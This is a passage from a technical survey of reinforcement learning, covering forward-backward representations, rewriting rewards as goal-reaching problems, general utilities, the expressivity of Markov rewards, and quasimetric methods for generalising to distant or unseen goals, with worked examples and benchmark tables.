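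Earlier results were more favourable to FB. In 2023, Touati and colleagues compared it on 13 tasks with successor features, using ten different ways of learning $\varphi$. FB did best overall and, with a good dataset, reached 85% of the score of an agent trained on the same data with the task's rewards. Features based on the Laplacian, which vary smoothly along the environment's transitions, also did well, but in the 2026 comparison they scored only 228 on the walker and 125 on the cheetah. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented every method because previous papers report inconsistent results on these benchmarks. The rankings evidently depend a lot on implementation.

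Zheng and colleagues tuned the weight of the imitation term, the weight of the loss on $B$ and a setting for the rewards separately for each domain. One-step FB was sensitive to the two weights, and increasing $d$ did not consistently help. A user who doesn't know the future rewards has no task scores for making these choices. Both versions also did worse on recordings of highly suboptimal behaviour.

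One-step FB is also a useful starting point if the user can train further once the reward is known. On two tasks, it needed less new experience than FB to reach the same performance, and less than half as much as an agent that started from scratch.

### Describing every possible future

FB learns one future for each task vector. Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, instead describe all the futures that any policy could produce. Let $q(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time in which the agent is in $s$ and takes action $a$. For every state, the conservation law for visits must hold:

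$$\sum_a q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\Pr(S_0=s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,q(s',a').$$

These equations are linear and contain no policy. Their solutions therefore form a flat surface, and one can write each solution as $q=\Phi c+b$, where the columns of $\Phi$ are fixed basis functions, $b$ is a fixed offset and only the coordinates $c$ depend on the policy. Given weights $w$ on states and actions, the best policy solves a linear programme:

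$$\max_c\ w^\top(\Phi c+b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi c+b\ge0.$$

The constraint is necessary because a share of time cannot be negative.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch". Suppose the agent starts in state 1 and $\gamma=0.9$. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the shares of time it spends staying in states 1 and 2. The conservation law then determines the shares for switching, which are

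$$\frac{1-c_1-0.9c_2}{1.9}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{0.9-0.9c_1-c_2}{1.9}.$$

(The first basis vector printed in the paper has wrong entries, but the paper's constraints agree with these formulas.) All four shares are non-negative inside a triangle with corners at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,0.9)$. At these corners, the agent respectively always switches, always stays in state 1, or moves to state 2 and stays there. For a weight of 1 on state 2, the corners have values of 0.474, 0 and 0.9, so the agent should move to state 2 and stay there. Changing the reward changes these values but not the triangle.

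This also explains why adding optimal goal values fails. The sum of 1.62 in the fork would require occupancies of 0.81 for both $g_1$ and $g_2$, but no point on the surface with non-negative shares has both. The fork has eight state-action pairs and six equations, so two coordinates describe every possible future from $s_0$.

A large environment has too many coordinates for an exact solution, so the agent learns a limited number of basis functions from recordings. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that this produces near-optimal policies for a given reward without further interaction. Using a finite set of basis functions leaves out some behaviours, whereas the finite $B$ in FB leaves out some rewards. The agent must also search for the coordinates whenever the reward changes, while FB only computes an average. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*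 (2026) points out that the practical method also requires a discrete codebook of policies.

### Which tasks to train on

Other recent work keeps FB but changes how the agent trains or uses it. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), for example, addresses the distribution of task vectors used in training. Touati and Ollivier drew these vectors at random, but suggested using likely rewards instead if the user knows them. Zheng and colleagues drew half at random and built the other half from $B$ at recorded states, so that the agent also trained on single goals. A random vector may represent a reward that nobody would want, and training on it uses some of the representation's limited capacity.

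The data matter at least as much, because FB can learn only about recorded transitions. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines FB with an exploration method for agents that move from simulation to the real world. With a fixed dataset, the policies $\pi_z$ may choose next actions outside it. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of the extrapolation errors that can result. One-step FB avoids these errors while learning $F$ and $B$ because it uses only recorded next actions, but its policy can still choose unrecorded actions afterwards.

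The agent can also look for a better task vector after it has seen the reward. If the factorisation is exact, no other $z$ gives a better policy than $z_R$. If it is approximate, another policy in the family may do better, and the agent can estimate the Q-function of any $\pi_z$ as $F(s,a,z)^\top z_R$. Taking the best of several such estimates is generalised policy improvement again, with policies from the FB family. Touati and Ollivier suggest it for rewards whose task vectors are unlike those in training, though they did not need it in their experiments. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) argues for adding an adaptation mechanism that searches the family this way. But the estimates all use the same $z_R$, so the search cannot help if $z_R$ is zero. The agent would then have to try several policies and compare the rewards it receives.

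## Rewriting a reward function as a single goal

A goal is a special kind of reward, but one can also turn any bounded reward function into a single goal. In *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals*, Zheng, Bastankhah, Liu and Eysenbach do this by adding two states to the process. The best policy for reaching one of these states is then the best policy for the original reward.

### The construction and its proof

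First, scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 by subtracting the lowest possible reward and dividing by the range. Then add a success state $g_+$ and a failure state $g_-$, which the agent can never leave. At every step, the process continues as before with probability $\gamma$. Otherwise it ends, and the scaled reward $r(s)$ of the current state is the chance that it ends in success:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}\gamma\,P(x\mid s,a) & \text{for an original state } x,\\ (1-\gamma)\,r(s) & \text{for } x=g_+,\\ (1-\gamma)\,(1-r(s)) & \text{for } x=g_-.\end{cases}$$

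The chance that the process is still running at step $t$ is $\gamma^t$, whatever the agent has done. Since the chance of stopping is the same in every state, the runs that survive are a fair sample of all runs, and $S_t$ has the same distribution in them as in the original process. A surviving run then ends in success at the next transition with probability $(1-\gamma)\,r(S_t)$. Adding up over all steps gives

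$$\Pr(\text{success})=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(S_t)]=(1-\gamma)V^\pi(s),$$

which is the normalised return. This is the random check from earlier, with a coin toss at the end. Someone looks in on the agent at the random time $\tau$ and declares success with a probability equal to the reward of the state it is in.

In the fork, the earlier rewards of 1, 1 and 1.5 become 2/3, 2/3 and 1 after scaling. An agent that goes right reaches $g_3$ if the process survives two steps, which has probability 0.81, and every run that ends there is a success. Runs that end sooner are failures, because $s_0$ and $K$ have no reward. Going right therefore succeeds with probability 0.81 and going left with probability $0.81\times2/3=0.54$, so the agent should go right, as before.

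If episodes can end in the original process, shifting every reward as part of the scaling changes the incentive to end them, as with the step penalty earlier. To prevent this, one has to turn any state where an episode ends into one the agent stays in forever, with its own scaled reward.

The construction is older than its use in goal-conditioned learning. Zwick and Paterson (1996) used it to turn games with discounted payoffs into games in which one player tries to reach a "1-sink" and the other tries to stop it. They showed that the values of both games satisfy the same equations, which have a unique solution, so the equivalence holds even with an opponent. In *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, Toussaint and Storkey (2006) proved a similar result. They drew the horizon from a geometric distribution, gave the agent a reward of 0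 or 1 only at the end, and showed that the probability of receiving a 1 is $(1-\gamma)V$. Planning then means inferring which actions were likely, given that the agent received the reward.

The equality needs the plain probability of ever reaching $g_+$. Most goal-reaching methods discount the goal as well. If the agent discounts its arrival in $g_+$ by a factor $\beta$ per step, the occupancy of $g_+$ is

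$$(1-\gamma)\,\beta\sum_{t\ge0}(\beta\gamma)^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(S_t)].$$

The agent therefore maximises the original reward with a discount factor of $\beta\gamma$ instead of $\gamma$. If both are 0.9, the product is 0.81, and the total weight on all steps falls from 10 to 5.3. Letting the process continue with probability $\gamma/\beta$ corrects this, as long as $\beta$ is larger than $\gamma$. For an intended discount of 0.9 and $\beta=0.99$, this probability is 0.909.

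### What the rewriting costs

The equivalence shows that reaching goals is at least as hard and as general a problem as maximising discounted rewards. A method that could reach any goal in any environment could also maximise any bounded reward. Zwick and Paterson used the construction in a similar argument to show that their reaching games are at least as hard to solve as discounted games.

But $g_+$ is unlike the goals in earlier sections. It is an artificial state, so a user can't show the robot a picture of it. The agent can also enter it in one step from any state with a positive reward, though usually with a small probability, so it isn't far away in any useful sense.

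The reward is also now part of the dynamics, so the agent can no longer reuse its successor measure when the reward changes. The probability of ending in $g_+$ from each state is the normalised value function for one particular reward, so the agent has to learn it again for any other reward.

The extended process also makes outcomes noisier. The fork is deterministic, so one run along each route is enough to compare their returns. In the extended process, each run ends in success or failure, and it takes about 22 runs along each route before the gap between 0.81 and 0.54 is twice its standard error. An agent that knows $r(s)$ could use that probability directly instead of waiting to see how the run ends, but this is ordinary value learning again.

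Hindsight relabelling also loses most of its usefulness. It works because learning to reach nearby states helps the agent reach distant ones, but here learning to reach an original state doesn't help the agent reach $g_+$ in the same way. A failed run ends in $g_-$, so relabelling it with its final state trains the agent to reach $g_-$. Relabelling is also biased towards lucky outcomes, which is a risk here because whether a run succeeds is partly luck.

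### Cliff Walking and River Swim

*Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* includes two experiments. In Cliff Walking, the agent crosses a grid of 48 states from a random start to a goal while avoiding a cliff. Its reward is 0 at the goal, −100 for stepping onto the cliff and −1 elsewhere. Ordinary Q-learning trained on 100,000 transitions from the original process, and four goal-reaching methods trained on 100,000 transitions from the extended process. The four were goal-conditioned Q-learning with hindsight relabelling, the same method without it, contrastive RL, and a method that learns shortest distances. The experiment measured how often each agent reached the goal in the original grid, over 100 attempts and four training runs.

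Q-learning quickly reached 100%, but none of the goal-reaching methods did. Relabelling made little difference, as expected. The post attributes the shortfall to noise in the new transitions and the difficulty of exploring when all the reward comes at the end.

The range of the rewards probably made things much worse. When the rewards are rescaled so that −100 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1, an ordinary step gets 0.99, only 0.01 less than a step at the goal. At $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that reaches the goal in ten steps and stays there would succeed with probability 0.9935, and one that wanders forever without falling would succeed with probability 0.99. Telling these two agents apart by the same standard as in the fork would take more than 5,000 runs of each. A cliff penalty of −10 would widen the gap between an ordinary step and the goal to 0.1, and would probably still keep the agent off the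 cliff. So the experiment is good evidence that the conversion can fail badly, but weaker evidence about how well it works with well-chosen rewards.

In River Swim, the agent must swim right along a chain of states against random setbacks. The right end gives a reward of 1, and moving left anywhere else gives a distracting 0.005. Here the agents gathered their own data in five training runs. On short rivers, Q-learning in the original process learned faster and performed better than goal-conditioned Q-learning in the extended one. On longer rivers with longer horizons, the goal-conditioned version did as well or better.

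The post takes this as a sign of better exploration over long horizons. Another possible reason is that the conversion hides the distracting small reward. At $\gamma=0.99$, a move to the left would end in success only once in 20,000 times, so the agent would rarely see anything that drew it back. That would help when small rewards are misleading and hurt when they are useful hints. One small chain isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

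Toussaint and Storkey had more success with their version, but their problem was easier because their planner was given the transition probabilities. In a maze of 100 by 100 squares, it needed fewer evaluations of those probabilities than two standard planning methods. They credit this largely to its use of the known starting state, which let it skip irrelevant parts of the maze, and note that one could give the standard methods a similar advantage.

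### Objectives that no fixed reward describes

Rewards and goals can be translated into each other, so they share the same limits. Both score a policy by a weighted sum of its occupancies, so neither can express objectives that are not weighted sums, such as visiting all places equally often or matching the distribution of states in a demonstration. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as optimising an arbitrary function $f$ of the occupancy, called a general utility. The ordinary return is the case where $f$ is linear.

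Suppose the agent in the fork should end in each of the three goals equally often. It must go left with probability 2/3 and then choose either branch at $J$ with equal probability, which gives each goal an occupancy of 0.27. No fixed reward makes this policy better than all others, because for any reward on states and actions, some deterministic policy does at least as well as every random one, and a deterministic policy always ends in the same goal. A reward of 1 on all three goals makes this policy optimal, but gives every other policy the same score.

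The even spread exists only across runs, since each run still ends at one goal. An agent that must visit several places within one run needs a different objective.

The usual remedy is a reward that changes with the policy. If $f$ is smooth, its derivative with respect to the occupancy of a state measures how much a little more time there would change $f$ under the current policy. To measure evenness, one can use the entropy, $f(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$, here summed over the three goals. Its derivative is $-\log p(x)-1$. Under the coin-tossing policy, this gives 0.60 for $g_1$ and $g_2$ and −0.10 for $g_3$, so the agent should go left more often. At the even policy, all three goals give 0.31, so the agent has no reason to change. The agent has to adjust gradually, because if it maximised the first set of rewards, it would always go left and never visit $g_3$ again.

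*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) builds an algorithm on this idea for concave utilities, which include entropy and the negative squared distance to an expert's occupancy. The agent estimates its current occupancy, computes the temporary rewards, adds a bonus for poorly explored parts of the environment, and takes a small step towards a better policy. If the transitions have a suitable low-dimensional structure, the number of trajectories it needs grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the optimum, apart from an error that depends on the class of policies. Halving the shortfall therefore takes about four times as much data, as it does for an ordinary reward, or about sixteen times as much in the version that discards old data.

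Uncertainty about the reward can also lead to a nonlinear objective. Suppose the user knows that only one of the three goals in the fork matters, but not which one. An agent that maximises the worst case should again spread its visits evenly, which guarantees an occupancy of 0.27 at the goal that matters. Any deterministic policy could miss it entirely. Liu and colleagues treat this as part of a larger problem, in which the utility used to judge the agent may differ from the one used to train it. They train policies against the worst utility within a given set.

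Computing a sequence of temporary rewards takes a new round of optimisation for every utility. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) instead extends the FB method, which prepares a family of policies in advance. Standard FB isn't enough because its policies may all be deterministic. With one state and two actions, for example, FB may have no policy that chooses each action half the time, which is the most even behaviour.

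Soft FB trains its policies with a bonus for randomness. The length of the task vector $z$ controls the size of this bonus, so actions are uniformly random at length 0 and become nearly deterministic as the length approaches 1. Every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability is optimal for some reward plus the bonus, and such policies can approximate any other policy arbitrarily closely. With an exact factorisation, Soft FB's policies therefore include a nearly optimal one for every differentiable utility, though the agent is not guaranteed to find it. In practice, the agent samples 1,024 task vectors, estimates the occupancy of each corresponding policy and keeps the policy with the best utility.

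The table shows scores, averaged over three training runs, in a simple environment where the agent jumps to a point in the plane and stays there. Both methods use a flow-matching model to estimate occupancies.

| Objective | FB | Soft FB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Imitating a random demonstrator | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Even exploration | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Reward with a constraint | 0.00 | 0.65 |
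| Worst case over several rewards | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The result for the constraint is very uncertain (±0.52). On a simulated walker, soft FB raised the entropy of the visited states from 12.6 to 14.0, and the joint entropy of states and actions from 9.9 to 18.0. Much of the joint gain evidently comes from more varied actions, so a user who only cares about covering the state space can expect a smaller improvement.

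### When a reward is enough

Some tasks are not stated as a function of occupancy. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they find tasks that no Markov reward (one that depends only on the current step) can express.

Some of these cases matter little in practice. If the only acceptable policy in the fork is "go right, and turn to $g_1$ at $J$", no reward can distinguish it from "go right, and turn to $g_2$ at $J$", because an agent that goes right never reaches $J$.

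In their other main example, which matters more, an agent passes through two states with the same two actions in each, and it should choose a different action in the second state than in the first. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so any combination of them is optimal, including the policies that repeat an action. Similarly, no reward on positions and moves can express the grid task "always move in the same direction" when the direction is left open.

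Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test for whether a suitable reward exists in a finite environment. They compute the discounted visits of every acceptable policy, and of every other policy that differs from one of them in a single action. A fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so requiring the acceptable policies to have equal value, and higher value than the others, gives a list of linear constraints on the unknown rewards. A linear programme finds the rewards with the largest margin between the two groups, and if that margin is zero, no reward works.

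The experiments applied this test to small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, where each task was a random set of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies may not resemble what users want, but the result shows that the failures aren't limited to a few contrived cases. Some tasks also have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may be unable to write one.

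*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that these counterexamples don't fully describe which tasks a Markov reward can express. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) answer that question for preferences over histories, the sequences of observations and actions an agent might experience. They prove that a Markov reward can represent such preferences if and only if five axioms hold.

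Four of the axioms are the standard ones for expected utility. The user can compare any two prospects, and the comparisons contain no cycles. Independence means that if the user prefers $A$ to $B$, mixing both with the same chance of $C$ doesn't change this. Continuity means that if $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some lottery over $A$ and $C$ is as good as $B$. Together these axioms guarantee that there is a utility $u$ over whole histories such that the user prefers one prospect to another exactly when its average $u$ is higher.

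The fifth axiom concerns time. Putting the same first step $h$ in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but only by a factor that depends on that step:

$$u(h\cdot A)-u(h\cdot B)=\gamma(h)\,\big(u(A)-u(B)\big),\qquad 0\le\gamma(h)\le1.$$

Let $B$ be the empty history, with utility 0. Then $u(h\cdot A)=u(h)+\gamma(h)\,u(A)$, which is a Bellman equation with $u(h)$ as the reward for the first step. The discount $\gamma(h)$ may vary from step to step, so this is somewhat more general than the fixed $\gamma$ used here.

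The task of choosing two different actions violates the fifth axiom. After action 1 the user prefers action 2, and after action 2 the user prefers action 1, but a factor that is never negative can't reverse a preference. Recording the previous action in the state fixes this, because the reward can then depend on whether the present action is different. In general, as long as the first four axioms hold, one can reward each step by how much it adds to the utility of the history so far, although the agent may then have to remember the whole history.

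More memory does not help when preferences violate independence. Suppose the user of the fork wants the highest scaled return but allows an occupancy of at most 0.405 for $g_3$. Always going to $g_3$ breaks the limit, so the user prefers always going to $g_1$, which returns 0.54. Now suppose each option is mixed equally with always going to $g_1$. The mixture that includes $g_3$ just meets the limit and returns 0.675, while the other still returns 0.54. The user's preference therefore reverses, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained objectives can violate both independence and continuity.

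A preference for exploring evenly also violates independence, because under that preference a coin toss between $g_1$ and $g_2$ is better than either one for certain. For such preferences, the designer has to optimise the utility of the whole occupancy or accept a reward that only approximates what the user wants.

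## Testing generalisation to new and more distant goals

A designer can write down a reward for any goal state, but the agent may never have practised reaching that state. The identity between values and occupancies holds for each goal separately, so we can't predict from the value of $g_1$ how the agent will behave when its goal is $g_2$.

Blier and colleagues point out that TD learning on a table with one entry per state and goal treats every goal as an independent problem, so nothing learned about one goal transfers to another. With deterministic rewards, learning $M$ this way and then computing $MR$ gives the same values as ordinary TD on $R$. If the agent in the fork trains only on $g_1$ and $g_3$, its entries for $g_2$ keep their initial values however long it trains, so at $J$ it has no reason to take the branch to $g_2$.

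Any generalisation has to come from somewhere else. A network that receives the goal's coordinates will tend to produce similar outputs for neighbouring goals. An agent can also use the structure of paths, since a route to $J$ followed by a step from $J$ to $g_2$ is a route to $g_2$.

### Joining known paths

Forward TD adds an observed transition to the front of known paths. Suppose the agent knows that $s_0$ leads to $J$, and then moves from $J$ to $g_1$ for the first time. The forward update changes the entry from $J$ to $g_1$, but the entry from $s_0$ to $g_1$ does not change until the agent next goes from $s_0$ to $J$.

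The backward equation, $M=I+\gamma MP$, gives an update that adds the transition to the end of known paths instead. This increases the entry to $g_1$ from every state that leads to $J$ at once. If the policy goes left, the entry from $s_0$ to $J$ is 0.9, so a full-sized update adds the direct path's contribution, $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, to the entry from $s_0$ to $g_1$.

Both updates lengthen known paths by one step at a time. Blier and colleagues also derive a Bellman–Newton update, which joins two known paths:

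$$M\ \leftarrow\ 2M-M^2+\gamma MPM.$$

The last term joins two known paths with one transition. It counts long paths repeatedly, and the other terms correct for this. Once $M$ is complete, $\gamma MPM$ counts a path of $n$ steps $n$ times, because any of its $n$ transitions could be the link. $M^2$ counts it $n+1$ times, because the path can be split at any of its $n+1$ states. The total is $2-(n+1)+n=1$.

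To see how quickly this works, suppose $M$ contains all paths of fewer than $n$ steps. Then $(I-\gamma P)M=I-(\gamma P)^n$, and the update gives

$$2M-M(I-\gamma P)M=M+M(\gamma P)^n,$$

which contains all paths of fewer than $2n$ steps. Starting from $M=I$, ten such updates cover paths of up to 1,023 steps, while the forward or backward update would need 1,023. The name comes from Newton's method, which gives the same formula for inverting $I-\gamma P$. This calculation assumes that $P$ is known. With sampled transitions, Blier and colleagues find the update less robust to noise, so it needs smaller learning rates, and they call the version for neural networks "numerically fickle".

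The backward equation fails once the policy depends on the goal. It adds up visits to the states just before the goal, which is valid only if all those visits come from the same policy. If $K$ in the fork had a second exit, to $g_1$, an agent could reach $g_1$ through either $J$ or $K$, each of which has a best value of 0.9 from $s_0$. The agent can take only one route, so the correct value of $g_1$ is 8.1, but adding the visits along both routes would give 16.2.

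### A distance that respects waypoints

For goal-dependent values, an inequality takes the place of the backward equation. An agent can always go to $g$ by way of some waypoint $w$, so its best route to $g$ is at least as good as its best route through $w$. To express this as a distance, let $T_g$ be the hitting time of $g$, and define

$$d(s,g)=-\log\ \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^{T_g}\mid S_0=s\big].$$

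The distance from a state to itself is 0. The triangle inequality, $d(s,g)\le d(s,w)+d(w,g)$, follows in three steps.

1. Let the agent follow the best policy for $w$ until it arrives there, and then the best policy for $g$. If the two stages take $T_w$ and $T'$ steps, the agent has reached $g$ by step $T_w+T'$ at the latest.
2. The process forgets its past when the agent arrives at $w$, so $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T_w+T'}]=\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T_w}]\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T'}]$.
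3. The best policy for $g$ scores at least this product. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum and reverses the inequality.

(The two-stage policy has to remember whether it has visited $w$. For a single goal, though, some policy without memory does at least as well.)

In the fork, the distances from $s_0$ to $J$ and from $J$ to $g_1$ are both $-\log0.9=0.105$, and the distance from $s_0$ to $g_1$ is $-\log0.81=0.211$. The first two distances add up to the third, apart from rounding, because the only route to $g_1$ goes through $J$. The distance from $g_1$ back to $s_0$ is infinite. A distance that can differ by direction is called a quasimetric.

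The definition also covers routes that may fail. The earlier gamble, which reaches the goal at step 2 half the time and otherwise never, has a distance of 0.904. A route that always reaches the goal in about 8.6 steps has the same distance.

Myers and colleagues (2024) define a "successor distance" as the smallest value of $\log\big(p(g\mid g)/p(g\mid s)\big)$ over all policies. This equals $d(s,g)$ by the hitting-time factorisation. They equate it with the hitting time when arrival is certain and the agent can stay at the goal, but this omits a factor of $\log(1/\gamma)$, which is 0.105 here.

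A contrastive critic almost provides this distance already. Subtracting its output at $s$ from its output at $g$, with $g$ as the goal both times, cancels the unknown $p(g)$ and leaves the log ratio. The result describes the average past policy rather than the best one, but distances under any fixed policy satisfy the triangle inequality too. Myers and colleagues therefore build the inequality into the critic:

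$$f(s,a,g)=c(g)-d\big((s,a),g\big).$$

Here $c$ is an ordinary network, and $d$ is one that satisfies the triangle inequality whatever its weights. It maps each input $x$ to two vectors, $h(x)$ and $k(x)$, and outputs

$$d(x,y)=\max_i\,\max\big(0,\,h_i(x)-h_i(y)\big)+\lVert k(x)-k(y)\rVert.$$

The first part can differ by direction, and the second is an ordinary distance. If the recordings connect $s$ to $w$ and $w$ to $g$, but never $s$ to $g$, this network cannot make the distance from $s$ to $g$ longer than the sum of the distances from $s$ to $w$ and from $w$ to $g$. An ordinary critic can make it longer, and contrastive training encourages this because $g$ appears only as a negative example for $s$.

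Myers and colleagues tested this on navigation in a plane, with four types of one-way recordings that the agent had to combine. The agent reached about 80% of random goals, compared with about 50% for the best alternative. The alternatives included contrastive RL without the inequality constraint, so this is good evidence that the constraint helps. In the large ant maze with diverse data, adding the constraint raised contrastive RL's success rate by 20 points, to 74.5%. However, OGBench's carefully tuned version of contrastive RL scored slightly higher than that without the constraint, so differences in implementation may explain the gain.

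Quasimetric RL uses the same kind of network to learn the number of steps between states. It keeps the distance across each recorded transition to at most one step, and pushes other pairs of states as far apart as the triangle inequality allows. Without this pushing, the network could learn straight-line distance, which also satisfies the triangle inequality but leads the agent into walls. The method assumes deterministic movement, so it treats lucky transitions as dependable. In Park and colleagues' OGBench results, it steered a point through a large maze with 86% success, but succeeded only 4% of the time in a maze of the same size with random teleporters.

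### Four kinds of new goal

An agent can do well on some kinds of new goal and badly on others, so it is worth testing them separately.

| New goals | How to build the held-out set | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Near trained goals | Never use states in small patches of the goal space as training goals | Success dips inside the patches, and the agent stops at the nearest trained goal |
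| Further away | Train on pairs of starts and goals up to a fixed distance apart, covering the whole space, and test at two and four times that distance | The agent reaches nearby goals but wanders, or heads straight for a distant goal and hits a wall |
| Requiring joined recordings | Choose pairs that no single recording connects, although the data contain every leg of the route | The agent passes the junction and continues along a recorded route to somewhere else |
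| New combinations of features | Exclude some combinations, such as "red block left, blue block right", but keep each feature value in other combinations | The agent gets one feature right and ignores or undoes another |

Hindsight relabelling can spoil any of these tests by turning held-out states into training goals, so experimenters have to apply the exclusions after relabelling. For tests of distance, they have to exclude pairs of start and goal, because the same state may be near one start and far from another. Training a second agent without the exclusions and testing both agents on the same goals also helps. If both fail, the goals may be hard even for an agent that trained on them.

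### Goals outside the training region

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, held out whole regions of goals, a harder test than holding out small patches. In one set of tasks, the recordings showed a robot arm pushing a box around the right half of a table, and the tests placed the box, its goal or both in the left half. Other tests moved the goals further away or higher up. The results table gives average success rates in percent over five training runs, on 9 familiar tasks and 17 new ones.

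| Method | Familiar | New | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 91.2 | 70.9 | 78% |
| WGCSL | 88.1 | 62.1 | 70% |
| GoFAR | 83.3 | 40.5 | 49% |
| CQL with relabelling | 68.7 | 46.5 | 68% |
| Plain imitation with relabelling | 62.3 | 28.8 | 46% |

The first three methods imitate recorded actions but give more weight to those that seem better for reaching the goal. GOAT, which Yang and colleagues propose, also gives more weight to pairs of states and goals for which its value estimates disagree. CQL learns values and lowers them for actions absent from the data.

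Yang and colleagues conclude that weighted imitation generalises better than this kind of pessimism. The last column makes this less clear, because CQL keeps about as much of its success as WGCSL does, and more than GoFAR. CQL does badly on new goals partly because it does badly on familiar ones. The evidence for weighting itself is stronger. When Yang and colleagues gave better actions more weight in plain relabelled imitation, success on the new tasks rose from 28.8% to 53.1%.

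An agent's success also depends on whether the new goals require new actions. After training only on near goals, GOAT moved the arm to far goals 91% of the time. When it had to slide an object to the goal, its success rate fell from 77% for near goals to 25% for far ones. Sliding an object farther probably takes a harder push than any in the recordings, whereas a longer reach mostly repeats familiar movements.

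Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss in performance when the goals change. The bound is the sum of the imitation error, the flaws of the policy being imitated, the shift in starts and goals, and a term for limited data, all multiplied by $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the multiplier is 20,000. The bound suggests which terms to reduce, but it is too loose to guarantee anything about a realistic agent.

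### Goals further away

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that train on nearby goals and then have to reach distant ones. Their argument rests on *planning invariance*: a policy has this property if it takes the same action for a distant goal as for a suitable waypoint on the way there,

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\pi(a\mid s,w).$$

Suppose such a policy acts optimally for every pair of states less than a distance $c$ apart. For a goal up to $2c$ away, the policy already acts optimally for a waypoint about halfway there, and it takes the same action for the goal. Repeating the argument extends this to $4c$, $8c$ and eventually every distance. Myers and colleagues prove this for policies that minimise a quasimetric.

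The agent must already handle nearby goals from every starting state. A random policy doesn't, so it fails even though it is perfectly planning-invariant. The result therefore concerns new pairs of familiar states, not unfamiliar states. The halfway waypoint must also lie on a best route, so that the distances of the two legs add up exactly to the total distance. The triangle inequality alone doesn't guarantee this. Straight-line distance satisfies the inequality, and it can give the right action for every pair of states a few steps apart but the wrong one for two states on either side of a long wall.

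In a small navigation task, Myers and colleagues first estimated the average number of steps between states from short recordings. They then repeatedly replaced each distance with the shortest total distance through any waypoint, as in a shortest-path algorithm. With the corrected distances, the agent generalised almost perfectly to distant goals. Adding a planner barely helped, as one would expect of a planning-invariant policy.

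In experiments with neural networks, $\eta$ is the share of its success that an agent keeps each time the distance to the goal doubles. It was about 0.8 for a quasimetric network and about 0.5 for a network based on Euclidean distance between learned vectors. An unconstrained network did worse than both. At these rates, three doublings would leave the quasimetric network with about 51% of its original success and the Euclidean network with about 13%.

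They also define an agent's *reach* as its success added up over all distances, in units of the distance at which it still always succeeds. Each doubling adds a band of distances twice as wide as the one before, so the reach is

$$1+\eta+2\eta^2+4\eta^3+\dots=1+\frac{\eta}{1-2\eta}\qquad\text{for }\eta<\tfrac12,$$

and infinite for larger $\eta$. An infinite reach sounds better than it is. At $\eta=0.8$, an agent keeps only 11% of its success after ten doublings.

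The ant results are more modest. Myers and colleagues trained several methods on starts and goals at most 10 metres apart and tested them at longer distances. Every method succeeded less often at these distances, and the size of the drop depended on both the learning algorithm and the network architecture. The quasimetric network again kept more of its success than a standard one in tests of up to 50 metres, in a winding ant maze and with a humanoid.

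### Goals that require joining recordings

OGBench tests joining by providing two kinds of dataset for the same maze. In the "navigate" data, an agent travels between random places in long recordings. In the "stitch" data, each recording covers at most four cells of the maze, so the agent may have to combine up to eight recordings. The table gives success rates in percent for a point agent, which is easy to control. GCIVL is a variant of GCIQL that learns only state values.

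| Maze and recordings | GCIVL | GCIQL | Contrastive | HIQL | Quasimetric RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, long | 45 | 34 | 39 | 58 | 86 |
| Large, short | 12 | 31 | 0 | 13 | 84 |
| Giant, long | 0 | 0 | 27 | 46 | 68 |
| Giant, short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Only quasimetric RL joins recordings reliably here, so the triangle inequality evidently supplies much of what the data leave out.

This advantage largely disappears when the body is harder to control. With an ant in the large maze, quasimetric RL's success rate falls from 75% to 18% when the recordings are short, while HIQL still reaches 67%. Good estimates of the distance between places evidently don't help much if the policy cannot turn them into leg movements. In the giant maze with short recordings, no method gets the ant to its goal more than 2% of the time.

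### New combinations of features

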